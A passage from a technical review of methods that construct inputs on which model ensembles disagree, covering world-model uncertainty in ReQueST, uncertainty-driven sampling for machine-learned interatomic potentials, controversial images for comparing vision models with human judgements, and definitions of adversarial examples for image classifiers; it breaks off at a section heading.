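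Other methods use trained models to write the examples. *PRIMT* (2025) edits a preferred trajectory at a key step so that the preference reverses, which indicates that the step mattered. For reward models that score text, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, because looking only for disagreement could have found responses that both models score well, but to different degrees. The method keeps a response only if the reward models disagree on it significantly more than on an ordinary model's responses, and it defines out-of-distribution by this threshold.

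### When the dynamics model is wrong

ReQueST uses its dynamics model, also called a world model, both to produce the videos and to score their realism. If that model is wrong, the agent can fail even if a person labels every frame correctly, because its actions won't lead where the video showed. A common safeguard is to train several dynamics models and distrust any imagined behaviour for which their predictions differ.

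Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this safeguard on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on top of a fixed image encoder and compared the predictors' disagreement with the real error in the block's position. Disagreement and error were fairly well correlated (0.56) one step ahead under familiar conditions. The correlation had fallen to 0.22 by 15 imagined steps, which is shorter than the 50-step questions ReQueST used in Car Racing.

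The signal failed more seriously when the physics changed. On a slippery floor, the position error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames in each predictor's input with copies of the current one to remove all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. The predictors had not been using the block's motion, probably because the training data contained only one level of friction and the current frame and action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. They could not disagree about something that none of them used, so Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble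 would help. They studied only one task and trained their predictors for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they were copying, but that model did not use the motion either.

Two other studies found related failures. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement correlated with prediction error at 0.678 when actions resembled those of a trained agent, and at 0.027 when they were random. This is a problem for constructed questions, which often involve unusual actions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that imagined trajectories in another type of world model can drift back towards familiar states, so disagreement shrinks while error grows. If those states are also rewarding, the model predicts too much reward. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps but became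 a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

These results concern disagreement about what will happen next, but the same limit applies to ReQueST's uncertainty objective, which measures disagreement about reward. In the apple task, for example, each reward model in the ensemble takes a single frame as input, so the models could not disagree about whether an apple had just been eaten.

Comparing a prediction with the actual next frame did reveal the slippery floor, but the robot has to act first, so this check can't screen imagined behaviour. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses preference labels to correct the world model itself, and chooses which comparisons to have labelled. It reports that 1,600 labels reduced the model's prediction error and epistemic uncertainty.

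## Molecules: letting physics say which inputs occur

Chemists also train networks to imitate a simulator, and they have a formula from physics for how often each state occurs. These networks, called interatomic potentials, take a set of atoms and their positions and output the energy of that arrangement. The slope of the energy gives the force on each atom. A molecular dynamics simulation uses these forces to calculate where every atom will be about half a femtosecond (5×10^−16 seconds) later, then recomputes the forces and repeats the process thousands or billions of times.

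The training labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), which estimates the energy from how the electrons are distributed. *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a calculation can take hours, while a trained potential predicts the result in milliseconds. But the potential is only reliable near its training data. If a simulation reaches an unfamiliar arrangement of atoms, wrong forces can push them into an even less familiar one, until they collide or the molecule breaks apart.

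### Moving atoms towards disagreement

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, look for these arrangements before a simulation runs into them:

1. Train an ensemble of five networks on the existing DFT results.
2. Take a known arrangement *X* and shift its atoms by small random amounts δ.
3. Adjust the shifts by gradient ascent to make the networks disagree about the forces, while keeping the arrangement probable.
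4. Calculate the true energy and forces of the result, add them to the training data, and return to step 1.

The search in step 3 solves

$$\max_\delta\; p(X_\delta)\,\sigma_F^2(X_\delta), \qquad p(X)=\frac{1}{Q}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar E(X)}{kT}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the predicted forces, $\bar E$ is the average predicted energy, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *Q* is the same for every arrangement, so it does not affect which one scores highest. Taking logarithms gives the general objective, with the logarithm of the force variance as the uncertainty score and λ = 1.

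The exponential is the Boltzmann weight, which is proportional to the probability of an arrangement in a system at equilibrium at temperature *T*. This gives the clearest definition of "natural" among the cases so far, because it doesn't require collecting typical examples or training a generator.

### Whether the simulations improved

The first test used an artificial energy surface with two valleys and training data from only the deeper one. The ensemble initially predicted a single valley, and the search led it to the second. Over more than 100 repetitions, training on randomly shifted points instead gave a median error two to three times higher, despite using more points.

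For ammonia, the ensemble started with 78 arrangements and gained 30 per round. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues counted a simulation as failed if, for example, two hydrogen atoms came closer than 0.8 ångströms (an ångström is 10^−10 metres). All the simulations failed with the first ensemble, while 83% succeeded with the third and 63% with an ensemble trained on random shifts.

For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that resembles a piece of protein, the search adjusted two rotation angles instead of shifting atoms separately, which is a poor way to rotate part of a molecule. Some rotations forced atoms into each other. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues discarded the most extreme results because these interfered with training, and simulations that started near those angles remained unstable.

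The largest test involved zeolites, porous minerals with other molecules inside. The initial training set had more than 17,000 DFT results, but many simulations collapsed.

| Potential | New training examples | Unstable simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One network | none | 23% |
| Ensemble of five | none | 20% |
| One network | 4,879 frames from simulations | 8% |
| Ensemble of five | 543 arrangements from the search | 3% |

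The search used a ninth as many new examples. Some of the difference between 8% and 3% may come from averaging five networks, which alone had reduced failures by three percentage points. The 4,879 frames were not chosen for their uncertainty, so the test does not compare the search with picking the most uncertain frames.

### Temperature as a choice

The Boltzmann weight depends heavily on temperature. The table compares an arrangement at the energy minimum with one 0.5 electronvolts (eV) above it, a small gap compared with the few eV usually needed to break a chemical bond. The last column gives the factor by which the force variance must be higher in the second arrangement for the search to choose it over the first.

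| Temperature | Relative weight at 0.5 eV | Variance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (room temperature) | 4×10^−9 | 250 million times higher |
| 1,500 K | 0.02 | 48 times higher |
| 10,000 K | 0.56 | 1.8 times higher |

At 300 K the search would hardly leave the energy minimum. For all three molecular systems, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set *kT* to 20 kilocalories per mole, or about 10,000 K, because they said they wanted uncertainty, rather than a low temperature, to limit the search. Ammonia would decompose at that temperature, and they ran their ammonia simulations at 500 to 1,000 K. Relative to the true frequencies at 300 K, their search has a λ of only about 0.03. Physics gives an exact definition of "natural" once someone has chosen a temperature, but the temperature they chose mainly excluded violent collisions.

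A low temperature would also have excluded some of the most useful arrangements. In many chemical reactions, atoms must pass through a high-energy arrangement. They spend only a tiny share of any simulation in it, but an error there gives the wrong reaction rate.

Another weakness of the weight is that its energies come from the networks under test, and the search targets inputs where those networks are likely to be wrong. An energy error of 0.5 eV changes the weight by a factor of 250 million at 300 K but only 1.8 at 10,000 K, so a high temperature also makes the search less sensitive to the networks' errors.

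Such mistakes occurred in a test on 112 materials described in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026), a review of more than seventy studies. The potentials had very small errors on ordinary test data, but about 9% of the materials still behaved wrongly in rare events. For silver gallium selenide, the potential had an energy minimum that does not exist, and for copper iodide it lacked one that does. The missing minimum is the more serious problem for a weighted search, because its predicted energy is too high, so it looks improbable and the search avoids it. The search can reach a false minimum, which looks probable, and a DFT calculation can then correct it. In this test, choosing uncertain arrangements with a penalty on high predicted energy corrected the potentials for both materials after about 300 further calculations.

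The formula also gives the probability of one exact arrangement, which can mislead when a state includes many arrangements. Suppose an unfolded molecule has 0.1 eV more energy than a folded one but can take 100 times as many shapes. At 300 K, each unfolded shape is only 2% as likely as a folded one, yet the molecule is unfolded about twice as often as it is folded. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues state in their preprint that they disregard this effect of entropy.

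The Boltzmann weight compares arrangements of the same atoms, so it can't determine which substances a potential should cover. One project in the review by Chepkasov and colleagues searched over elements, compositions and crystal structures for hypothetical crystals on which three networks disagreed about the energy. Labelling 3,373 of them reduced the average error from about 0.6 to 0.045 eV per atom. Rules of crystal symmetry defined which crystals were allowed, and they didn't require that anyone could make them.

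### Letting a simulation find the arrangements

The more common approach is to run a simulation with the current potential and label the frames on which it is uncertain. In one version, the simulation pauses whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold and continues after the potential has been retrained with a new DFT calculation. Chepkasov and colleagues report that a potential for silver iodide trained this way needed only 39 calculations and reproduced the sharp increase in silver-ion mobility near 420 K.

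If the potential is accurate, the simulation's frames automatically follow the Boltzmann distribution, including the effect of entropy, but rare arrangements seldom appear. A bond vibrates roughly 10^13 times a second. If each vibration at 300 K has a 4×10^−9 chance of crossing a 0.5 eV barrier, a simulation needs about 50 billion steps to produce one crossing. At 1,500 K it needs about 10,000, but the molecule may also break apart. Gómez-Bombarelli told MIT News that earlier methods were slow to arrive at the right model because they had to run the full simulation many times, retraining after each failure.

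Uncertainty-biased dynamics combines the two approaches. It subtracts a multiple τ of the uncertainty *u* from the predicted energy, so that the simulation drifts towards uncertain arrangements. Over a long run, it visits each arrangement with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar E(X)-\tau\,u(X)}{kT}\right)$$

This amounts to sampling from the general objective, with λ = *kT*/τ. Chepkasov and colleagues describe an example with acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. An ordinary simulation produced no jumps in half a nanosecond at 350 K, while a biased one produced 90. Heating the ordinary simulation to 620 K produced 48 jumps.

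Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, compared biasing with heating on alanine dipeptide. Potentials trained with biased simulations at 300 K had less than a thirteenth of the energy error of those trained with ordinary simulations at 300 K or 600 K. Ordinary simulations at 1,200 K did about as well as the biased ones and eventually covered slightly more of the possible shapes. But the test data also came from a simulation at 1,200 K, which favoured any method that reached high-energy shapes. The methods might have ranked differently on arrangements typical of 300 K. With biasing, though, the user doesn't need to find a temperature that is high enough to reveal new shapes but too low to destroy the molecule.

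In metadynamics, an older technique, a chemist picks a few coordinates, such as bond angles, and the simulation avoids values it has already visited. *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables* (Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty as the coordinate.

All these methods can push a simulation into physically impossible arrangements of atoms. Zaverkin and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates usually understate the real error, so a simulation can enter such arrangements before its estimated uncertainty reaches the threshold that should stop it. They rescale the estimates using a small set of arrangements with known errors.

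Cezar and colleagues also rescale the uncertainty, but then search for arrangements with a chosen error instead of the largest error. In tests on water, the average error was close to the target, compared with about twice the target without rescaling. The method was accurate only for moderate targets, because the data used for rescaling contained few large errors. Starting from a single arrangement of liquid water, one type of potential needed about 80 training examples before all its simulations remained stable for two nanoseconds. The search needs no Boltzmann weight, because the limit on the error keeps the atoms from moving too far from arrangements like those in the training data.

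### Where uncertainty fails to track error

Since about 2023, many chemists have started from large potentials that other groups trained on millions of DFT results covering much of the periodic table. These potentials tend to predict energies that are too low for unusual arrangements, such as surfaces, defects and atoms partway through a move. In one study that Chepkasov and colleagues cite, the average error for the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross was 0.34 to 0.49 eV. At 300 K, a barrier 0.4 eV too low makes the Boltzmann weight of the crossing arrangement about five million times too large.

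Uncertainty estimates for pretrained potentials work better in some settings than in others. For defects in crystals, disagreement among six potentials had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the actual energy errors and 0.70 with the force errors. For chemical reactions, another study in the review found that the correlation between disagreement and error was weak and changed from one training round to the next. An uncertainty measure computed from the internal workings of one pretrained network did better there. Selecting cases with this measure reached a given energy error in 38% fewer rounds than selecting them at random.

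Whether a potential fails on a material can depend more on which elements the material contains than on where its atoms are. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) measured how much predictions for 200 materials changed when the atoms moved slightly, and compared this with whether the potential failed on each material's composition. The correlation was 0.04, and it was slightly negative among the 50 materials with the highest uncertainty, so checking only those 50 would have missed many of the failures.

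Gradient ascent on disagreement also relies on disagreement growing as errors grow. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested this by training ensembles of 100 networks on carbon and then stretching and compressing diamond, graphite and graphene. As the crystals left the range of the training data, disagreement at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ways of building an ensemble. Disagreement also levelled off in some tests with SchNet, the type of network that Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues used. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on carbon alone, so the result may not carry over to large pretrained potentials. Where it holds, gradient ascent will settle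 near the edge of the training range and never reach the worst errors, much as searches in latent space avoid the holes that a classifier labels confidently.

Ensemble disagreement can still indicate error outside the training data. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) trained an ensemble on ice and tested it on larger blocks of ice and on liquid water. In both tests, the atom with the most uncertain force also had the least accurate force prediction.

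Choosing uncertain examples may also matter less when the starting potential is good. The Chepkasov review reports a test on unusual silicon structures in which networks trained from scratch on 5% of the data had an energy error of 10.6 meV per atom with random examples and 8.3 with the most uncertain ones. Adapting a pretrained potential reduced the error to 3.9.

### A labeller that can answer almost anything

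People could not label the blurred images between a 5 and a 7, but a DFT calculation can return an energy even for an arrangement of atoms that no chemist would recognise as a molecule. A search at 10,000 K can therefore still produce useful training data. Repeating the calculation gives essentially the same energy, so very little of the networks' disagreement comes from label noise.

Zaverkin and colleagues report that the calculation often fails to reach a stable answer for physically impossible arrangements. Even when the answer is correct, Cezar and colleagues note, examples with overlapping atoms can make a potential less accurate overall.

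DFT is also an approximation, and networks that all learn from the same version of it will reproduce its errors without disagreeing. According to *Errors that matter* (2026), these errors are often the main reason predictions differ from experiments. The paper proposes training an ensemble on several kinds of quantum calculation and calibrating it against measured properties of simple materials and molecules, so that disagreement between the networks also reflects uncertainty in the labels.

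## Images on which two vision models disagree, judged by people

Vision scientists also ask people to label constructed images, but to test image classifiers as theories of how people recognise things rather than to correct them. They compare classifiers by how well their answers match people's. Ordinary images rarely show which classifier matches best, because good classifiers label nearly all of them correctly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore constructed images to which two models confidently give different labels. If one model labels an image a 3 and the other a 7, a person's answer counts against at least one of them, and against both if the person sees a 5 or no digit at all.

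Neither model's output alone would identify such an image. If each model assigns 99% probability to its own label and 1% to the other model's, each has a predictive entropy of only 0.08 bits, while the disagreement between them is 0.92 bits.

Golan and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a special case of controversial images, in which a model disagrees with the true label. An attacker usually makes only tiny changes to a labelled image, so that the true label stays the same. A search for controversial images can change every pixel by any amount, because the right label isn't needed until people provide it at the end.

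### Digits and small photographs

The 2020 experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. A pool of real digits would have contained few useful cases. For example, two of the nine digit models misclassify 0.47% and 0.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images. They can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 89 images, too few to cover the 90 possible ordered pairs of different answers.

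Each model gives a separate probability for every label, since an image may contain several objects or none. To find an image that model A labels *a* and model B labels *b*, the search maximises

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\}$$

The score is high only if all four terms are high. If model A gives 95% to a 7 but also 30% to a 3, the score can't exceed 0.70, and Golan and colleagues required at least 0.75. They would have preferred to choose images by how much a person's answer was expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right, but found this too difficult for complex networks without making strong assumptions.

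Each search started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient ascent. If the score ended below 0.85, the search restarted from new noise, up to five times. Ordinary gradient ascent often ended at poor local maxima for the digit models, but rarely for the photograph models. Estimating the slope from large changes in brightness first, then from smaller and smaller ones, reduced this problem.

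Starting from noise also made the results easier to interpret. When Golan and colleagues started from real digits, the images synthesised for two standard classifiers still looked like the starting digit, because a small change was enough to make the classifiers disagree. When the starting image is noise, anything recognisable in the final image must come from the models.

Images on which two standard classifiers disagreed usually looked meaningless to people. Adding scrambled digits, letters and pieces of photographs to one network's training data, as examples of images without digits, didn't fix this. The images became more recognisable when one of the models was generative, meaning that it had learned what images of each digit look like instead of only how to tell digits apart. Such a model gives a high score only to images that resemble a digit, so using it made the images more realistic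 even though the search had no realism term. When people saw a digit, it was almost always the one assigned to the generative model.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on slightly altered images chosen to fool it, had a weaker effect. It makes the classifier more robust, meaning that small changes to an image are less likely to alter its answer. When one of the two digit models had undergone one form of this training, the images showed traces of real digits. According to a later paper, described below, Golan and colleagues often got unrecognisable images when they set two robust models against each other. Their own paper reports this mainly for standard classifiers, and found that robust photograph models gave more recognisable images than robust digit models.

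Searching with robust models can still produce unrecognisable images because adversarial training constrains the models' outputs only near real images, and a pixel search that starts from noise may never get close to one. The classifiers have also learned only to separate the categories from one another, not from meaningless images. A confident label on such an image is a mistake, but it doesn't help locate the border between, say, cats and horses.

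### Which models predicted people best

Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Another 60 people rated photographs, in two runs of 420 controversial and 60 ordinary images. The table gives the correlation Golan and colleagues measured between a model's ratings and an individual person's, where 1 is a perfect match. For each task, it shows the better of two adversarially trained models.

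| Task | Model | Controversial images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Standard classifier | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Digits | Adversarially trained classifier | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Digits | Generative model with one VAE per digit | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Photographs | Standard classifier | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Photographs | Adversarially trained classifier | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Photographs | Hybrid of classifier and generative model | 0.35 | 0.83 |

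The generative digit model predicted people's judgements best on controversial images but worse than every standard classifier on ordinary ones. It came first overall partly because 88% of the images were controversial. The hybrid is stronger evidence for a generative element in human vision, because it has the same architecture as the standard photograph classifier in the table and predicted judgements better on both kinds of image. But its lead over the adversarially trained models on controversial photographs was not statistically significant, and a classifier first trained on ImageNet did better on ordinary photographs (0.89). No model predicted an individual's judgements as well as the average of the other participants' judgements did.

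The photograph task also pushed people to find something in every image. In pilot runs, a few people gave zeros to everything that wasn't a real photograph. Golan and colleagues then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25% to anything they were reminded of, and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognise objects. Some ratings may therefore reflect a vague resemblance rather than what people would have seen unprompted.

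### Searching an image generator for disagreements

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) avoided meaningless images by searching the inputs of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. They compared four robust ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

BigGAN generates an image from 128 random numbers and 1,000 weights that specify the category. Reznik and colleagues searched over the 128 numbers and only two category scores, one for each target class, so each candidate had 130 numbers. In a search for an image that one classifier would label "lion" and the other "garbage truck", BigGAN could blend the two categories in any proportion but could not include a third.

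They also limited the length of the noise vector ε to 11.5:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{11.5}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}\right)$$

Setting this limit means choosing which images count as natural. BigGAN was trained on 128-dimensional vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the average length of such vectors is about 11.3. About 38% of them are longer than 11.5, so the limit shortens many inputs that were typical in training, though usually only slightly. Within the limit, the search does not favour more probable vectors (λ = 0 in the general objective). A penalty on length would favour vectors near zero, which random sampling practically never produces.

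The limit on vector length affects the search from the beginning. The starting vector has a typical length of 11.3, and adding independent noise of about the same length gives the first candidates a length of about 16, so nearly all of them have to be shortened. At first, the search therefore mostly changes the vector's direction, which the limit does not restrict.

The choice to blend categories also affects realism. BigGAN was trained to generate one category at a time, so a half-lion, half-truck input is unlike anything in its training. Every search began with an even blend of categories. Some of the resulting images were easy to recognise, while others showed object-like forms that were hard to describe.

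To make the first classifier answer *A* and the second *B*, the search minimised

$$\mathcal L=-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where *f* is the probability that each classifier gives its target among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one is 1 and the other 0.01, it is 4.6, so fooling one classifier completely can't make up for failing on the other.

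The search used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws candidates from a normal distribution, scores them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have led to improvements. Because CMA-ES needs no gradients, it would also work on a model available only through an online service that returns probabilities. Each generation had 22 candidates, and a run lasted at most 500 generations, or 11,000 images. The final image came from the centre of the distribution.

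Reznik and colleagues used eight classes: bird, frog, dog, lion, ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane. These give 56 ordered pairs of different classes. They combined each class pair with each of six classifier pairs and ran eight searches from random starts per combination, for a total of 2,688. For each combination, they kept the three images on which the less confident classifier was most confident in its target. The original searches supplied 991 of the 1,008 images needed. Some combinations had fewer than three successes in eight attempts, so they ran extra searches for the other 17 images.

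### What people answered

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

People can answer differently, so even a perfect model of the average person would not match every individual. To estimate the highest score a model could reach, Reznik and colleagues predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. This usually works better than predicting it from one other person's answer. If nine in ten people chose the same label for every image, two random people would agree 82% of the time, but the majority label would match 90% of the answers.

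| Prediction | Images | Match with individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| One other person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of nine other people | Those targeting each of the four classifiers | 85.0–86.8% |

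Unclear images do not fully explain the poor match between the classifiers and people. When all ten people chose the same label, the targeted classifiers agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a person marked an answer as certain, the classifiers matched it 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of the other people matched it at least 92.6% of the time. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks agreed weakly with people, and the transformers showed no significant agreement.

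The 17 other classifiers, which were not used in the search, also disagreed about the images. On average, two of them gave the same answer on only 67.2% of the images. Classifiers that were more resistant to small changes in an image were not significantly better at predicting people's answers.

### What the 50% scores can prove

The targeted classifiers' scores must average 50%. The two classifiers in each pair give every targeted image different labels, and a person must pick one of the two, so the pair's rates of agreement with people add up to 100%. The four reported scores do add up to 200%. If one classifier had scored 86%, the other three would have had to average 38%.

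Two equally good classifiers would therefore score about 50% on their disagreements, whether both were very similar to people or very different from them. Scores near 50% show that no classifier was clearly better than the rest, but they don't measure how far any of them is from people. They can still rule out that one of the four matches people closely.

Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating answers from one classifier's predictions, adding enough random variation to reproduce the level of agreement between real people. That classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers on its own targeted images. A classifier with people's preferences would therefore have scored about as well as other people did, so the search had not made a low score inevitable.

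Comparing the targeted classifiers with people is unfair because the search looked for mistakes specific to two networks, not for images that would fool a particular participant. Individual people's vision may have similar weaknesses, but finding them would require thousands of judgements from one person during the search. The 17 untargeted classifiers provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than two people agreed with each other.

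That gap was measured on images selected to make robust classifiers disagree, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary photographs. All 21 classifiers in the study were robust to the same type of small change. Without standard or generative classifiers for comparison, the results don't show whether adversarial training brings a model's judgments closer to people's or further from them. Reznik and colleagues conclude only that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories, which their evidence supports.

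Because people had to choose between two labels, their 86% agreement shows that they shared a preference but does not show that they recognised the object. Someone can be certain that a strange grey shape looks more like a ship than a frog, even if they would never have called it a ship unprompted. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, people could give low ratings to every category.

The eight classes also cover only a small part of ImageNet. More than half of the class pairs combine an animal with a vehicle, and none involves a fine distinction, such as between two dog breeds. All the images came from one generator, BigGAN, at 128 by 128 pixels, and Reznik and colleagues enlarged them for classifiers that expect 224 by 224. Testing the classifiers on BigGAN images not altered by any search would help separate the effect of the generator from that of the disagreement.

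### Ordinary and constructed images compared

A 2026 review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte makes the general case for such images. Neural networks are so flexible that very different models can fit the same experimental data about equally well, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's summary of the review, *New Publication* (2026). In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about the review, Kriegeskorte adds that tests with such images usually show all the current models to be wrong, though some less so than others.

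Brain scans provide some support for this argument. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* reports that tests on synthetic images revealed differences between models that tests on natural scenes did not. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* reports that constructed image sets separated the layers of a single network much better than natural images did.

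The model that best predicts people's judgments on constructed images may not be the best on images they normally see, as the 2020 digit results showed. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* argues that researchers on both sides of this debate share the goal of describing how a system behaves over a wide range of inputs that engage its normal mechanisms. Controversial images widen that range, but a blend of a lion and a garbage truck may not engage vision in the normal way.

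In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared random and controversial images directly. They tested six networks with the same architecture but different training, and had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. Half of the image sets were random, and the other half were optimised to make the networks' predictions differ.

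Their search rewarded sets of images for which a network predicted the answers of a second copy of itself, trained from different random weights, better than any rival network did. If *d* is the network's correlation with the second copy minus the best rival's, the score is −exp(−10*d*). A lead of 0.5 gives −0.007, a tie gives −1 and a deficit of 0.2 gives −7.4, so the search concentrates on networks that are still hard to tell apart. The second copy keeps the search from exploiting accidents of a single training run. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each classifier, so some of the differences they found may be such accidents.

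The face study used two generators: the Basel Face Model, which builds a face from adjustable 3D shape and texture, and StyleGAN3, a GAN that produces realistic photographs. To keep the results realistic, Guo and colleagues limited the shape and texture settings of the 3D model. For StyleGAN3, they added a realism term, the logarithm of a face detector's estimated probability that the image contained a face. By this measure, an image is natural if it is recognisable as a face, however rare that face would be. They also excluded sets with visible flaws before choosing 12 of the 36 optimised sets for each type of image.

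| Type of face | Random images | Controversial images |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model, seen from the front | No significant differences between networks | Two networks trained on synthetic faces did worse than the other four |
| 3D model, seen from varying angles | Three networks shared the lead | A network trained to recover the 3D settings and one trained to reconstruct real photographs did best |
| StyleGAN3 | A network trained to identify people in photographs did best | The same network and one trained to classify objects did best |

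Controversial images generally increased the differences between networks without changing their order much. In the varying-angle test, the gap between two of the networks grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on a transformed correlation scale. Changing the generator, however, changed which network came first. This may be partly because some networks had an advantage on images like those in their training data. The network trained to recover the 3D settings was trained on faces made by the same 3D model, and the network that came first on StyleGAN3 images was trained on real photographs.

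The search therefore made it easier to tell the networks apart, but the choice of generator affected which one seemed most humanlike. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, calls its image sets "optimized" rather than "optimal" because a local search may miss better ones. Even a perfect search would not remove the generator's effect. When Guo and colleagues pooled all six conditions, three networks tied for first place: the one that recovered 3D settings, the one that identified people in photographs and the one that classified objects. Four of the six conditions used the 3D face model, so a different mix of generators might have produced a different ranking.

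## ImageNet classifiers under four definitions of an allowed input

Researchers who search for a classifier's errors, rather than its doubts, also have to decide which inputs count. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a model err, so what qualifies depends on the allowed set. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, start with the largest possible one. If *f* is the classifier and *O* is an oracle, an imaginary person who labels every image correctly, the adversarial examples are

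$$\{x : f(x)\neq O(x)\}$$

Most possible images look like static, for which no label is right. Researchers have narrowed the set in at least four ways.

### Small changes to a photograph

The most common restriction allows only images close to a photograph *x* whose label is known:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

With *p* = ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. With *p* = 2, ε limits the straight-line distance between the photograph and the altered image. Either way, the allowed images form a "norm ball" around the photograph. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels a little to increase the classifier's loss. After each change, it moves the image back into the ball if it has left.

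Nobody has to label the result, because the method assumes that such a small change leaves the label unchanged. If that assumption holds, a successful attack shows that the classifier's answer depends on something irrelevant to people. In tests by Collins and colleagues, PGD raised the error rate of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, from 5.3% to 99.4%.

One can also prove that no such attack exists. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier locally robust at *x* if it gives every image in the ball the same label as *x*. Suppose a classifier labels 600 of 1,000 test photographs correctly and a program proves local robustness at each of those 600. Then no attack within ε, including any not yet invented, can push its accuracy on the 1,000 photographs below 60%.

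The assumption about labels fails when ε is too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a bus can both be changed into the same uniform grey image, which can't have both labels. Mangal and colleagues therefore assume that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. Norms also measure change differently from people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible but is usually a large change in any norm.

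### Whatever a generator can draw

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, measure closeness in the latent space of a GAN instead. They train a second network, the inverter *I*, to estimate which latent vector would produce a given image. Then they look for the nearest vector whose image changes the classifier's answer:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\lVert z-I(x)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z))\neq f(x)$$

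Each round, the search draws 5,000 random vectors close to *I*(*x*) and generates an image from each. It widens the range by 0.01 per round until one of the images changes the classifier's answer. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests, which classify by combining decision trees. The nearest images that fooled a small neural network called LeNet were 1.61 away on average. Reaching that distance would take about 160 rounds and 800,000 generated images. A version that starts with a wide range and narrows it was about four times faster.

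Tests of the method used handwritten digits and small photographs of churches and towers, not ImageNet. In a pilot study with 20 digits, people said that 88% of the images that fooled a random forest and 71% of those that fooled LeNet looked handwritten.

The formula contains no oracle. It requires only that the classifier's answer changes, and a long enough step in latent space can change what the picture shows. For example, the search turned "church" into "tower" by sharpening roofs and narrowing buildings, so the new answer may sometimes have been right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small steps preserve the class. A person therefore has to check each picture in this set before a change of answer can be counted as an error, as with the generated digits described earlier.

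### Steering a diffusion model

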